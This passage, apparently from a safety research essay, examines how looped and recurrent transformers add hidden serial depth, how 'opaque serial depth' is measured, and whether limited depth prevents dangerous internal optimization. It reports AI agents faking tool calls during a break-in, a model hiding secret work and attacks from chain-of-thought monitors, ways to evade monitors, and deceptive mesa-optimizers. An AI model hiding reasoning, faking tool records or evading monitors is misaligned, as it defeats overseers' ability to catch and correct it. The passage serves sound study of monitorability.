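With recurrence, every token in the prompt adds depth as well as width, even if it is filler. In an ordinary transformer, a longer prompt adds only width. A recurrent approval predictor could therefore do thousands of dependent steps while processing a description of an action, before it output anything.

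Zhang and colleagues tested eight-layer versions on a task where each step either swaps two of five items or leaves them alone. They trained the networks on 32 steps and tested them on 256. The version with four decoder layers found the final order 97% of the time, while an ordinary eight-layer transformer did so less than 1% of the time. With one decoder layer, the network did no better than guessing. Feeding the vector back once every four tokens, instead of at every token, lowered accuracy at 64 steps from 100% to 20%.

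However, when each step could be any of the 120 permutations, all the versions did about as well as guessing. The network had enough depth to follow the permutations one at a time, but it didn't learn to do so in training.

The extra depth also slows training. An ordinary transformer can learn from all positions of an existing text at once, because no position depends on the last layer's output at an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues' decoder has to process the text in order. In their timing tests, training steps ran more than four times as fast without the feedback. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that any design as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits.

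### Feeding back the vector along with the word

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, feed the network's last vector back into it along with the written token. They combine the two using two small matrices, one that transforms the vector and one that uses the token to set how much of each number passes through. Their model has a billion weights, 24 layers and a vector of 1,536 numbers. The combination adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate a token.

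Wang and colleagues point out that recurrence doesn't increase the total depth of generating text, because writing T tokens already takes about T passes in a row. But a chain of dependent steps can now run through all those passes without going through the tokens, which they acknowledge makes chains of thought harder to monitor.

The design affects a model that writes at length much more than one that outputs a single rating, because a model can read its prompt in one ordinary pass and the feedback starts only when it begins writing. An approval predictor that outputs a single rating would gain depth only if it ran extra passes over the prompt, which the design also allows.

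To avoid training one token at a time, Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the network in parallel, shift all the final vectors one position to the right, and run the text again with the shifted vectors as added input. The second pass trains the network to use a vector from one token earlier, and a third pass extends this to two tokens. Most of the training uses a single pass. In one schedule, 22% of the training used two passes and 3% used three, which increased the compute by 28%. The three-pass training kept the network stable over hundreds of tokens, whereas without it the network became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training.

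The gains were modest. After further training to follow instructions, this version got 71% on GSM8K with feedback and 68% without. An ordinary model trained on the same amount of text got 68%, and one trained on two and a half times as much got 70%. Before that further training, a model from a smaller run often wrote shorter reasoning with the feedback on, as we would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the vectors.

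Another of their experiments suggests that the model rarely builds long hidden chains. They took four solutions that the model had written with feedback, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct its internal vectors from the text alone. After three parallel passes, the reconstruction gave the same next token at 99.88% of positions, and more passes hardly improved it. If the vectors had carried a calculation through hundreds of dependent steps, three passes should not have been enough to reproduce them. The model seems to use the feedback mostly to look back a few tokens, as it was trained to do. Longer training with feedback, or reinforcement learning, might change that.

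### How sharing a cache can add depth

A looped transformer can gain the same kind of hidden chain from a change that seems to affect only memory. When a transformer writes text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Raschka explains that a looped network normally needs separate cache entries for each loop because the vectors differ from one loop to the next. Loop 3 of a new token then reads what loop 3 stored for earlier tokens. Information can't pass from a late loop to an early one in this setup, so a cap of ten loops limits the depth of a pass.

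Geiping and colleagues save memory by letting loops share slots. If the network runs ten loops but has only five slots per token, loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 stored, and so on up to loop 10.

The second token's loop 1 reads the results of the first token's loop 6 from the first slot, so the second token begins with five loops of work already done. By its own loop 6 it has added five more, and it stores the result in the first slot for the third token's loop 1 to read. The longest chain is 10 loops for the first token, 15 for the second, 20 for the third and about 5,000 for the thousandth. Each token still gets at most ten loops, and the chain runs through these stored results without passing through the text.

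The chain grows only when the network processes tokens one at a time, as it does when generating text. If it processes a prompt all at once, every position runs loop 1 before any position reaches loop 6, so a position running loop 1 has no output from later loops to read.

Whether sharing adds depth also depends on which cache entries the loops share. If every loop read only what loop 1 had stored, no information could pass from late loops to early ones. A looped model's depth therefore depends on how its cache works as well as how many loops it runs.

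Huginn can share its cache without retraining. An earlier version of *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* reports that it scored 5.86 on a conversation test with four cache slots, compared with 5.63 in its standard form. Sharing therefore did no harm, but the result doesn't show that the model used the extra depth, since it had never trained with the shortcut. Sharing may work less well in other models. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice, tried using one cache for both passes and got worse results.

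Geiping and colleagues also describe a more direct connection between tokens, in which Huginn starts each token's loop from the last state of the previous token instead of from random vectors, as it normally does. This saved one or two loops per token on average. It also carries a state along the text, so in principle the depth again grows with every token.

### Why most models use few loops

Huginn's design allowed 132 layers, but it took three attempts to get a network that used them. The earlier version of the paper describes the failures. In the first attempt, the loop mixed the positions together until the network had nearly the same vector for every token. In the second, the network learned to ignore the previous loop's output, so its predictions were equally good with 1 loop or 32, even though it was as deep as the successful network. The successful third attempt used different normalization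 and a much lower learning rate.

Looping also tends to make the vectors grow, because each time the same layers run, they add something similar to the vectors through the shortcut connections. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the perplexity of small mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model with 350 million weights had a perplexity of 20 without looping, 24 with three loops and more than 1,300 with six, which means training had collapsed.

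The proposed remedy, LOOM, shrinks what each layer adds, feeds in the original input on every loop, and lets each loop use a set of weights selected for it. With these changes, the same model reached a perplexity of 14.8 at nine loops. Part of that improvement is hard to interpret. LOOM trains on three loops at a time, so with exactly three loops it should be the same as training on all the loops together. Yet the two methods gave perplexities of 18 and 27, which suggests that the runs differed in some other way.

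Even when looping is stable, the same computation could be used in other ways. Four loops take about as much computation as four times as many layers. *SMELT* (2026) points out that most studies compare a looped model with an ordinary one that has the same number of weights, which gives the looped model more computation. Huginn scored five times as high on GSM8K as an unlooped twin, but training it took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights.

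Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, tried to make a fairer comparison. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights and runs each of its 27 layers twice. They compared it with an ordinary 48-layer model with 30 billion weights that took the same time to train, and Loopie began to outperform it after about 600 billion tokens. Loopie did about 1.4 times as much computation in that time because it needed less memory, which let it use the hardware more efficiently. It applies 54 layers in total, only six more than the ordinary model, so looping mostly replaced stored layers and added little depth.

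Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the benefit of each further loop fell quickly. *SMELT* also finds that two loops are best, but in other experiments the best number was higher. He, Li and colleagues ran a second comparison that kept the computation roughly equal by using fewer weights in each loop. Perplexity fell from 18.4 without looping to 17.4 with two loops and 16.5 with five, then stopped improving. The five-loop model applied 50 layers where the unlooped one applied 10, in effect exchanging width for depth. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), a model with four or five loops matched an unlooped model twice its size on reasoning tasks when both were trained with the same amount of computation, but it did worse overall.

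Loops also make a model slower and increase its memory use. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop can start only after the previous one finishes, and that the cache normally grows in proportion to the number of loops. ByteDance's Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, needs as much cache as an ordinary model with 192 layers. This memory use gives developers a reason to share cache entries, and sharing can add far more depth than another loop would.

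These obstacles mostly concern efficiency, which can change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that recurrence becomes more practical as developers spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. There, the model already has to generate text one token at a time, so recurrence sacrifices less parallelism. It also notes that developers could do most of a looped model's training with few loops and increase the number later.

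Huginn's users can already choose the number of loops for each question without changing the weights. So testing a looped approval predictor at four loops gives little evidence of what the same weights can do at 40.

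## Counting the serial steps that no one can read

The number of layers is a poor measure of hidden serial work when layers can run several times or pass vectors from one token to the next. Layers also differ in how much work they do. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed opaque serial depth, a measure that applies to any design. It is the length of the longest chain of dependent computing steps between two points where the model's state is readable text.

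### Counting the steps in a small network

Their method treats a network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers instead of bits. A gate can add two numbers, multiply them or pick the larger one. It can also apply a function to a single number if the function's graph consists of smooth pieces. Each gate counts as one step. Unlike the majority gates in TC0 circuits, these gates take at most two inputs, so adding n numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, or two steps for four numbers.

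The person doing the count first decides which points are readable. An algorithm then counts the steps along every path between those points and reports the largest count.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this on a small network that turns one number into another, using two hidden layers of four neurons each. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. Neurons in the first layer have only one input, so they skip the addition.

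| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The longest path therefore has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps, but this is only an upper bound on the depth. Depth is defined by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and nobody has a practical way to find that circuit for a large network. For this tiny network with fixed weights, the graph of the output consists of straight pieces, so a single gate can compute the whole function under the definition's rules, and the true depth is 1. A language model has far too many inputs for this method, but its true depth could also be well below the length of its longest path.

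Brown-Cohen and colleagues bounded the number of unreadable serial steps in Google's Gemma 3 models. They treated the input and output tokens as readable and everything in between as opaque. Each bound is for the longest prompt the model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

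In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers take 169 steps each, mostly to add up long lists of numbers. These layers attend to at most 512 tokens. The other four attend to the whole prompt, and doubling its length adds only two steps to each.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that does the count in seconds, while checking a count by hand can take hours. Its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones, since it gave 4,096 for one mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model. But this comparison is weak because the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and a prompt of 512 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the program's results for the newer Gemma 4 models, where a mixture-of-experts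 model had a higher bound (21,235) than a larger ordinary one (13,750).

### How depth grows in different designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worked out how depth grows as models get larger. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, T the number of tokens in the text and K the number of vectors in a hidden chain.

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
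| Ordinary transformer that reasons in text | L·(log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers | (L + T)·log D |
| Transformer that reasons in a chain of vectors | K·L·(log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion model with readable drafts | L·(log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory made up of vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

With recurrent layers, each step of a path goes either up a layer or along the text, so a path has at most L + T steps. In a chain of vectors, each new vector takes a full pass through the layers, so T vectors take L × T steps. For 64 layers and 10,000 tokens or vectors, ignoring the logarithms, the ordinary transformer has at most 64 serial steps, the recurrent network 10,064 and the chain of vectors 640,000.

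The recurrent formula overestimates the number of serial steps in designs such as Mamba, because a computer can merge their updates in pairs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, counts these designs as only moderately deeper than transformers, even when they run one token at a time.

A model with opaque memory can take an unlimited number of serial steps that no one can read, because each query can continue from what an earlier one stored. For example, the model might answer a thousand short questions, each time reading a vector from memory, working on it and storing the result. The steps would then form one chain through all thousand answers, even though each answer took little time.

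### When a vector counts as readable

A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Google's DiffusionGemma does this up to 48 times per block. Each revision passes to the next the current tokens, which people can read, and one vector per position, which they can't read directly.

Engels and colleagues get a depth of 608,016 if the vectors count as unreadable, because the longest opaque path then runs through all 48 revisions. That is 28.6 times the depth of the Gemma 4 model with the same basic design. If the vectors count as readable, the path ends after each revision and the depth is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. In practice DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the larger figure to about a third.

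To find out which count is fairer, Engels and colleagues tested how much information the model needs from the vectors. Each vector is a blend of token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. They kept the details for only the eight most likely tokens, or only for tokens with a probability above 3%. Either way, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. The more likely tokens were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one.

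This is good evidence for the lower figure on those tests. It shows that the model can do without hidden reasoning in the vectors, but they may still have room for it. Engels and colleagues warn that a lot of reinforcement learning on final results could make such vectors much harder to read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest similar tests for written reasoning. One is to paraphrase a chain of thought and see whether the model still does as well. If it does much worse, it may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, though unfamiliar phrasing alone can also lower a model's performance. Another is to ask questions about what the model did and see whether a reader of the chain can answer them. All these tests require a trained model, so they can't help a developer decide whether to train it.

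### A rule that works before training

Sheffield and colleagues did their work at Redwood Research, which first published it in September 2026. Their version of the measure depends only on a model's design, its planned training and how people will run it. They count a point as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. Every token it can output must get its meaning from that training, apart from a few with an obvious purpose, such as a marker for the end of a text. Developers also must not use the tokens to encode something else, such as the model's own vectors, or send training corrections back through them to an earlier pass.

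Invented tokens with no link to human language fail this test, as do blends of several tokens and DiffusionGemma's vectors. Redwood Research therefore counts DiffusionGemma as deep despite the experiments by Engels and colleagues. But a chain of thought passes even if ordinary reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can work out in advance. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning must pass through tokens that started out as language, and developers still have to check whether anyone can follow the reasoning.

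The rules for gates also differ, and depth figures are comparable only when these match. In Redwood Research's count, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10^26 gates. One gate can therefore multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative result with zero, which takes three steps under the earlier rules. Using this and other shortcuts, Redwood got a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the 4,490 in the earlier count.

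For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a prompt of S tokens, the depth under Redwood's rules is about

L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

A model with 64 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a prompt of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 64·(4·13 + 17 + 17) = 64·86 = 5,504, since 8,192 is 2^13 and 131,072 is 2^17. Doubling the prompt adds 64 steps, and doubling the length of the vectors adds 256. Running all the layers twice adds 5,504, and a chain of 1,000 vectors would bring the total to about 5.5 million.

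An agent's written notes don't add to this number. Its tools don't either, because Sheffield and colleagues don't count the computer an agent uses as part of the AI system. An agent that writes a program to try a billion plans therefore has the same depth as a chatbot on the same model. Depth also doesn't measure how many models work together. Redwood Research suggests that developers also track the most computing that any group of models does without communicating through text. That amount would jump if thousands of agents began to exchange vectors.

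### Open models and two outliers

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many weights is about twice as deep.

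Redwood Research uses this to estimate how fast depth would grow if developers kept building ordinary transformers. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If the number of weights used per token grows with the square root of compute, depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. Running the same layers twice could double depth in a single model generation.

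Two models have much more serial depth than you would expect from their number of layers. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 61 layers, and each layer twice runs a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Each run adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the measure, because a routine with 16 inputs and no learned weights can't do dangerous reasoning. The longest path that avoids these routines is 25% shorter than the longest path overall.

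The other outlier, Kimi-K3, uses recurrent layers whose updates mix the numbers in the state. Its extra depth comes from learned parts of the network, so Redwood Research finds it somewhat concerning, though less than the same depth from stacked layers. A better measure might give less weight to paths that involve little computation, but nobody has developed one yet.

### What we know about Astra

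The argument over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how hard it is to apply these measures to a model whose design is secret. The argument began when the technology news site The Information reported that Astra was a looped transformer. The claims that followed have very different kinds of support.

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It runs some of its layers more than once per token | Press report |
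| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Its reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI's published tests |
| It uses three or four loops | Outside guess based on Pachocki's statement |
| It is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models | Possibility raised by Sheffield and colleagues |

Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which suggests that Astra does loop. But *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki at length, and there he mentions only the depth of the "computation graph". Sheffield and colleagues, citing press reports, wrote only that Astra may be a looped transformer.

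The statement about depth is reassuring because it rules out long chains of vectors, if it covers everything that passes between tokens. But it is imprecise, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth and "within a factor of two" could mean anything from half to double. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced without contradicting Pachocki.

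OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed results on monitoring. A second model reads Astra's chain of thought and answers questions about what Astra did, such as whether a hint affected its answer. At most chain lengths, the monitor did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra often wrote short chains, or almost nothing, and left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed with longer chains.

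Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI asked models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

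Greater depth could explain part of this, since a model that can do more in each pass needs to write less. It is less clear why depth would help a model follow rules about its writing. Pachocki said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture, while Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with depth being a significant cause. Settling this would require comparing Astra with a shallower model trained the same way, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

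Astra still seems to need text for long reasoning. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and told it to solve them secretly while it worked on a programming task. A monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always noticed the secret work. Astra can do some tasks that need little reasoning without a chain of thought. In another test, OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Some of the successful attacks had no chain of thought, although a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

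### What developers could report

Pachocki promised more details about Astra's architecture. The most important is probably whether OpenAI can easily change its depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a coauthor of Redwood's measure, pointed out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low for now. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth with little or no further training, and whether that would make it more capable. It would also help to know whether loops share cache entries, since sharing can create long chains from one token to the next.

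Sheffield and colleagues want all developers to report their models' depth. A company that keeps its architecture secret could give the number as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public design, counting both by the same rules. Pachocki's statement comes close to this, but GPT-4's design isn't public. Sheffield and colleagues think the most important number is the greatest depth a company actually uses, though the greatest depth at which the model would still work well could also be informative. They also want companies to disclose when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, because the shallow model might learn skills it couldn't have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

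Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organization AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning. Kokotajlo argued that even if OpenAI went no further, other companies might, and that a standard would need technical specifications as well as political will. A common rule for counting depth could be one of those specifications, but the standard would also need to set a limit on depth.

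### How low is low enough?

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a threshold of 100,000 serial operations as part of a definition of an AI that relies mainly on text. The definition requires every longer path of computation leading to an answer to pass through words that make sense to at least some people. Roger did not present the threshold as a safe limit. By his count, a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so the threshold allows about 250 passes in a row without any text.

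Roger's operations are much larger units than the steps in the newer measures. GPT-3 has 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, so Redwood's formula gives it a depth of 96·(56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. In those units, 250 passes come to about two million steps, and the figure of 100,000 would allow only 12 passes. A limit on depth is therefore hard to interpret without the rules for counting steps.

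Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objects that even much lower limits may not rule out much. He had been asking experts in circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and they had so far agreed that a limit on depth helps significantly only if it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes this to mean hundreds of layers, since current models already perform far more than hundreds of operations.

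The mathematics of doubling supports Irving. In a maze with 131,072 points, the doubling method takes 17 rounds to find out whether a route connects two of them. In each round, a circuit of two-input gates needs one step to join pairs of shorter routes and 17 steps to check whether any of the 131,072 possible halfway points works. The total is 306 steps, far fewer than the 5,504 in the 64-layer example, and a real model would run out of width long before it ran out of depth.

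The performance of trained models without chain of thought (CoT) may be a better guide to a useful limit. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. If that held in general, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times as long. But the finding comes from comparing open models that differ in more than their layers, so some of the gains attributed to depth may have come from size or training. Extra loops also probably help less than extra layers with their own weights.

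The same post estimates that a model with twice GPT-4's depth couldn't reliably fake the record of its own tool use, but that one with 10 or 20 times the depth might. It also cites an estimate by Joey Yudelson that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model secretly does a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. These are rough guesses about particular ways of escaping oversight.

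A model may not need to work out a whole plan in its layers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face faked some of their tool calls. A model that found a way to do this could hide long stretches of its later reasoning inside the faked calls. It would then need only enough hidden depth to find that first trick, so a depth limit that rules out a complete hidden plan could still be too high.

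## Whether limited depth prevents dangerous internal optimization

The argument for trusting a shallow network is that dangerous optimization needs a long serial search and a single forward pass can't do one, so nothing the network computes within one pass is dangerous.

If P is larger than TC0, a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve every planning problem at every prompt length in one forward pass. It can still find plans that are short enough for its layers, and doubling shortens some long searches. We can grant that a pass has no room for a search of several hundred steps that no parallel method can shorten, but no theorem shows that dangerous optimization needs such a search. The claim that it does has to rest on other evidence.

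The answer also depends on what counts as optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network could do harm without searching if training had already done the search. So even a proof that a forward pass contains no optimizer wouldn't show that its output is safe.

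### Plans that need many steps in order

The argument works best for long plans in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose a network has the goal of copying a file out of a company computer system it has never encountered. It has to find an account that can read the file, a machine where that account works, and a connection from that machine to the outside. Its options at each step depend on what it has already found, and it can't have learned the plan in training because the system is new.

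If the prompt listed every machine and connection, this would be like solving a maze, and doubling could shorten the search. But some actions change what is possible later. Using an account may lock it, and deleting a log may alert an administrator. With 30 such changes, each of which may or may not have happened, the system has about a billion possible states, too many for a transformer to prepare an answer for each.

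Tests of trained models are consistent with this. Even GPT-6 Astra usually failed Subramani's question with six dependent steps, and Mészáros and colleagues' chess transformer played poorly on the strangest boards. But these results show only what particular networks have learned, and Astra already handles longer chains than earlier models.

Low depth probably makes elaborate deception harder too. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt's argument that, with long hidden reasoning, the OpenAI agents that faked tool calls in the Hugging Face break-in could have gone much further. They could have hidden each real command inside a fake one and had a program run the real command and disguise its result. An agent that had to write out such a scheme while devising it would be easier to catch.

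### Harm that needs little search

A network can use a strategy without searching for it in the same forward pass, because training can store the results of earlier searches. The chess transformer, for example, learned to predict evaluations that Stockfish had found by search. Language models also learn from a huge amount of text about how people lie, cheat and avoid getting caught, so a model may recognize a familiar opportunity to do these things without having to work out a strategy. Stored strategies are less reliable in unfamiliar situations, but a model could still do plenty of harm in familiar ones.

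Short plans can also fit into one pass, because a wide network has room to compare millions of them in parallel. Nobody has shown that a language model does this. The best evidence for anything similar comes from chess, where Leela's network seems to evaluate alternative lines of play a few moves ahead. But a harmful plan can be shorter than that, since leaking a password takes only one message.

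A model can make some harmful choices without comparing plans. Suppose an approval predictor has learned to overrate actions that give an AI system more access, but only when the description doesn't mention an audit. It can detect both conditions in parallel, then combine the results and raise the rating, so the whole rule may take only a few layers. This predictor isn't an optimizer by the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use.

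It is less clear why training would produce such a rule. Training would tend to remove the overrating if it made predictions worse, and would not have favored it if the conditions for it never arose. The rule might be left over from earlier training on other tasks, but harmful behavior can also have a simpler origin.

Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and in training it would behave the same way in either case. Similarly, if overseers approved of nearly every action that came with a detailed justification, the predictor might learn to rate the justification instead of the action. It would then rate bad actions highly whenever another system justified them in detail, and this mistake requires no search or hidden goal.

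A network can also pursue a goal over many passes without planning far ahead in any of them. The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained won games by choosing one move at a time. It didn't have to store a plan between moves, because each new position reflected the progress it had made. An AI agent could work toward a harmful goal in the same way, though its actions would be visible to anyone watching.

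### When training favors a learned optimizer

Even if a forward pass is deep enough to run a search, training may not produce a network that runs one. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that is itself an optimizer, and they use a simple model to explain when training would produce one. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, so picking the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits.

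Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the network will face N situations that each need a completely different response. Building a network that can do x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) of the P bits. Training divides the rest among the N situations, so the total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training supplies P = 1,000 bits of tuning, and each bit of search takes 50 of them to build, so that f(x) = 50x. A network with 20 bits of search uses up all 1,000 and gets 20 bits for each situation, however many there are. A network that doesn't search divides the 1,000 bits among the situations, so it gets 100 bits for each of 10 situations but only one bit for each of 1,000. The more varied the situations, the greater the advantage of building a network that searches.

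Hubinger and colleagues note that a network's limited computing power caps how many bits of optimization it can do. Low depth lowers that cap for serial searches, but a network can also search in parallel. Comparing a million plans in parallel amounts to about 20 bits of optimization, and the network needs only enough depth to judge one plan and pick the best. A shallow network can therefore gain a lot from searching if it is wide enough.

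"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model. Real situations usually have much in common, which makes stored rules more useful than the model implies. The 2019 paper also says that a simple network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks have since learned to play well in a single forward pass. The network in the chess engine Leela does look ahead, but much of what these networks know seems to be stored judgments about positions.

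The paper lists several other conditions that could make learned optimizers more or less likely. An approval predictor that runs once per action meets some of both kinds.

| Condition | Expected effect on learned optimizers | Approval predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Very varied situations | More likely, since a search can adapt to each one | Depends on the range of actions it has to rate |
| A preference for simple programs | More likely, since a search method can be simpler than a list of its answers | Probably present, as in most training |
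| A need to predict people | More likely, since people plan and a model of them may reuse that machinery | Present, because this is its whole task |
| Memory of earlier results | More likely, since it gives a search more time | Absent if it runs once and keeps no notes |
| A penalty on computing time | Less likely, since training does more of the work in advance | Partly present, because the number of layers is fixed |
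| Search built into the surrounding system | Less likely, since the network has less need to search | Present, because the system compares the ratings and picks the best action |

The need to predict people is the most worrying factor for an approval predictor. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting a person's behavior might require reproducing something like that person's judgment, including their motives for choosing one thing over another. Even if the predictor used this machinery only to produce accurate ratings, it would already contain machinery for planning.

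They also suggest that training can miss an optimizer that would perform well, because a search algorithm may not help until much of it is in place. This makes long searches less likely to arise than short ones, as in the star puzzles of Xu and colleagues.

### Small circuits and shallow circuits

If a penalty on computing time discourages learned optimizers, a strong enough penalty might eliminate them. Paul Christiano raised a version of this idea in *Open question* (2018), where he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". A daemon is a planner with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so serves those goals, and it may stop when that is no longer true.

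Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task can't be a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in can skip that reasoning, so it should be smaller, and it can never reach a different answer. This argument is hard to turn into a proof. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and its reasoning could be encrypted or so tangled up with the useful computation that no efficient method could separate the two. A proof therefore can't simply give a practical way to remove the daemon.

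Evan Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit could still cause the same harm by learning. Suppose the task is to classify images, and each input includes a new set of labeled examples. The smallest circuit might train a model on the examples and then run it. The model it trains doesn't have to be as small as possible, so Christiano's reasoning doesn't apply to it.

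Suppose this kind of learning takes the fewest gates for a group of tasks, and that on one of them it produces a deceptive model. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one large task, in which the starting state shows which of the original tasks to do. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same learning circuit, so it behaves deceptively on some inputs.

The construction assumes that such a group of tasks exists. One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn at all, when it could contain the finished solutions. Hubinger answered that, with enough different tasks, storing every solution takes more gates than learning them. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would fail but expected good rules of thumb to be more efficient than a search. Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. The construction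 thus turns a problem with many tasks into a problem with one, and whether learning would produce a deceptive model remains open.

Low depth would prevent much of this kind of learning in a forward pass, because training a model takes many updates that build on one another. It still allows simpler learning, such as finding the rule behind the example grids in ARC-AGI-1, which Astra usually does without written reasoning.

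Hubinger and colleagues extended Christiano's idea to depth. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, and described this as speculative. But size and depth are different limits, and reducing one often increases the other.

In a building with 1,000 rooms, one person walking through 1,024 doors makes 1,024 lookups in sequence. Doubling takes only 10 rounds but about 10,000 lookups, because a person in every room makes one lookup per round. Doubling is therefore the better method when depth is limited, but the single walk is better when size is limited.

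If a circuit can be any size and its gates can take any number of inputs, a lookup table can compute any function in depth three without any search. But a shallow circuit of unlimited size can also compare every possible plan at the same time, so low depth alone doesn't exclude optimizers. A transformer is shallow and very wide, so we couldn't conclude much about it even from a proof that the smallest circuits are safe.

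Training a transformer also doesn't search for the smallest or shallowest circuit. The number of layers is a cap, and training doesn't penalize a network for using all of them. In Hubinger's account, a deceptive model is slower than an honest one because it has to check whether training is over. But a transformer runs all its layers on every pass, so the check takes no extra time if it fits within them, and it can run alongside the main prediction. The check does take up weights that could have been used for something else, so training may select against it slightly. Christiano also didn't expect the answer about minimal circuits to matter much in practice, because nearly all realistic training methods strongly favor simple programs.

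### Predicting an overseer's long deliberation

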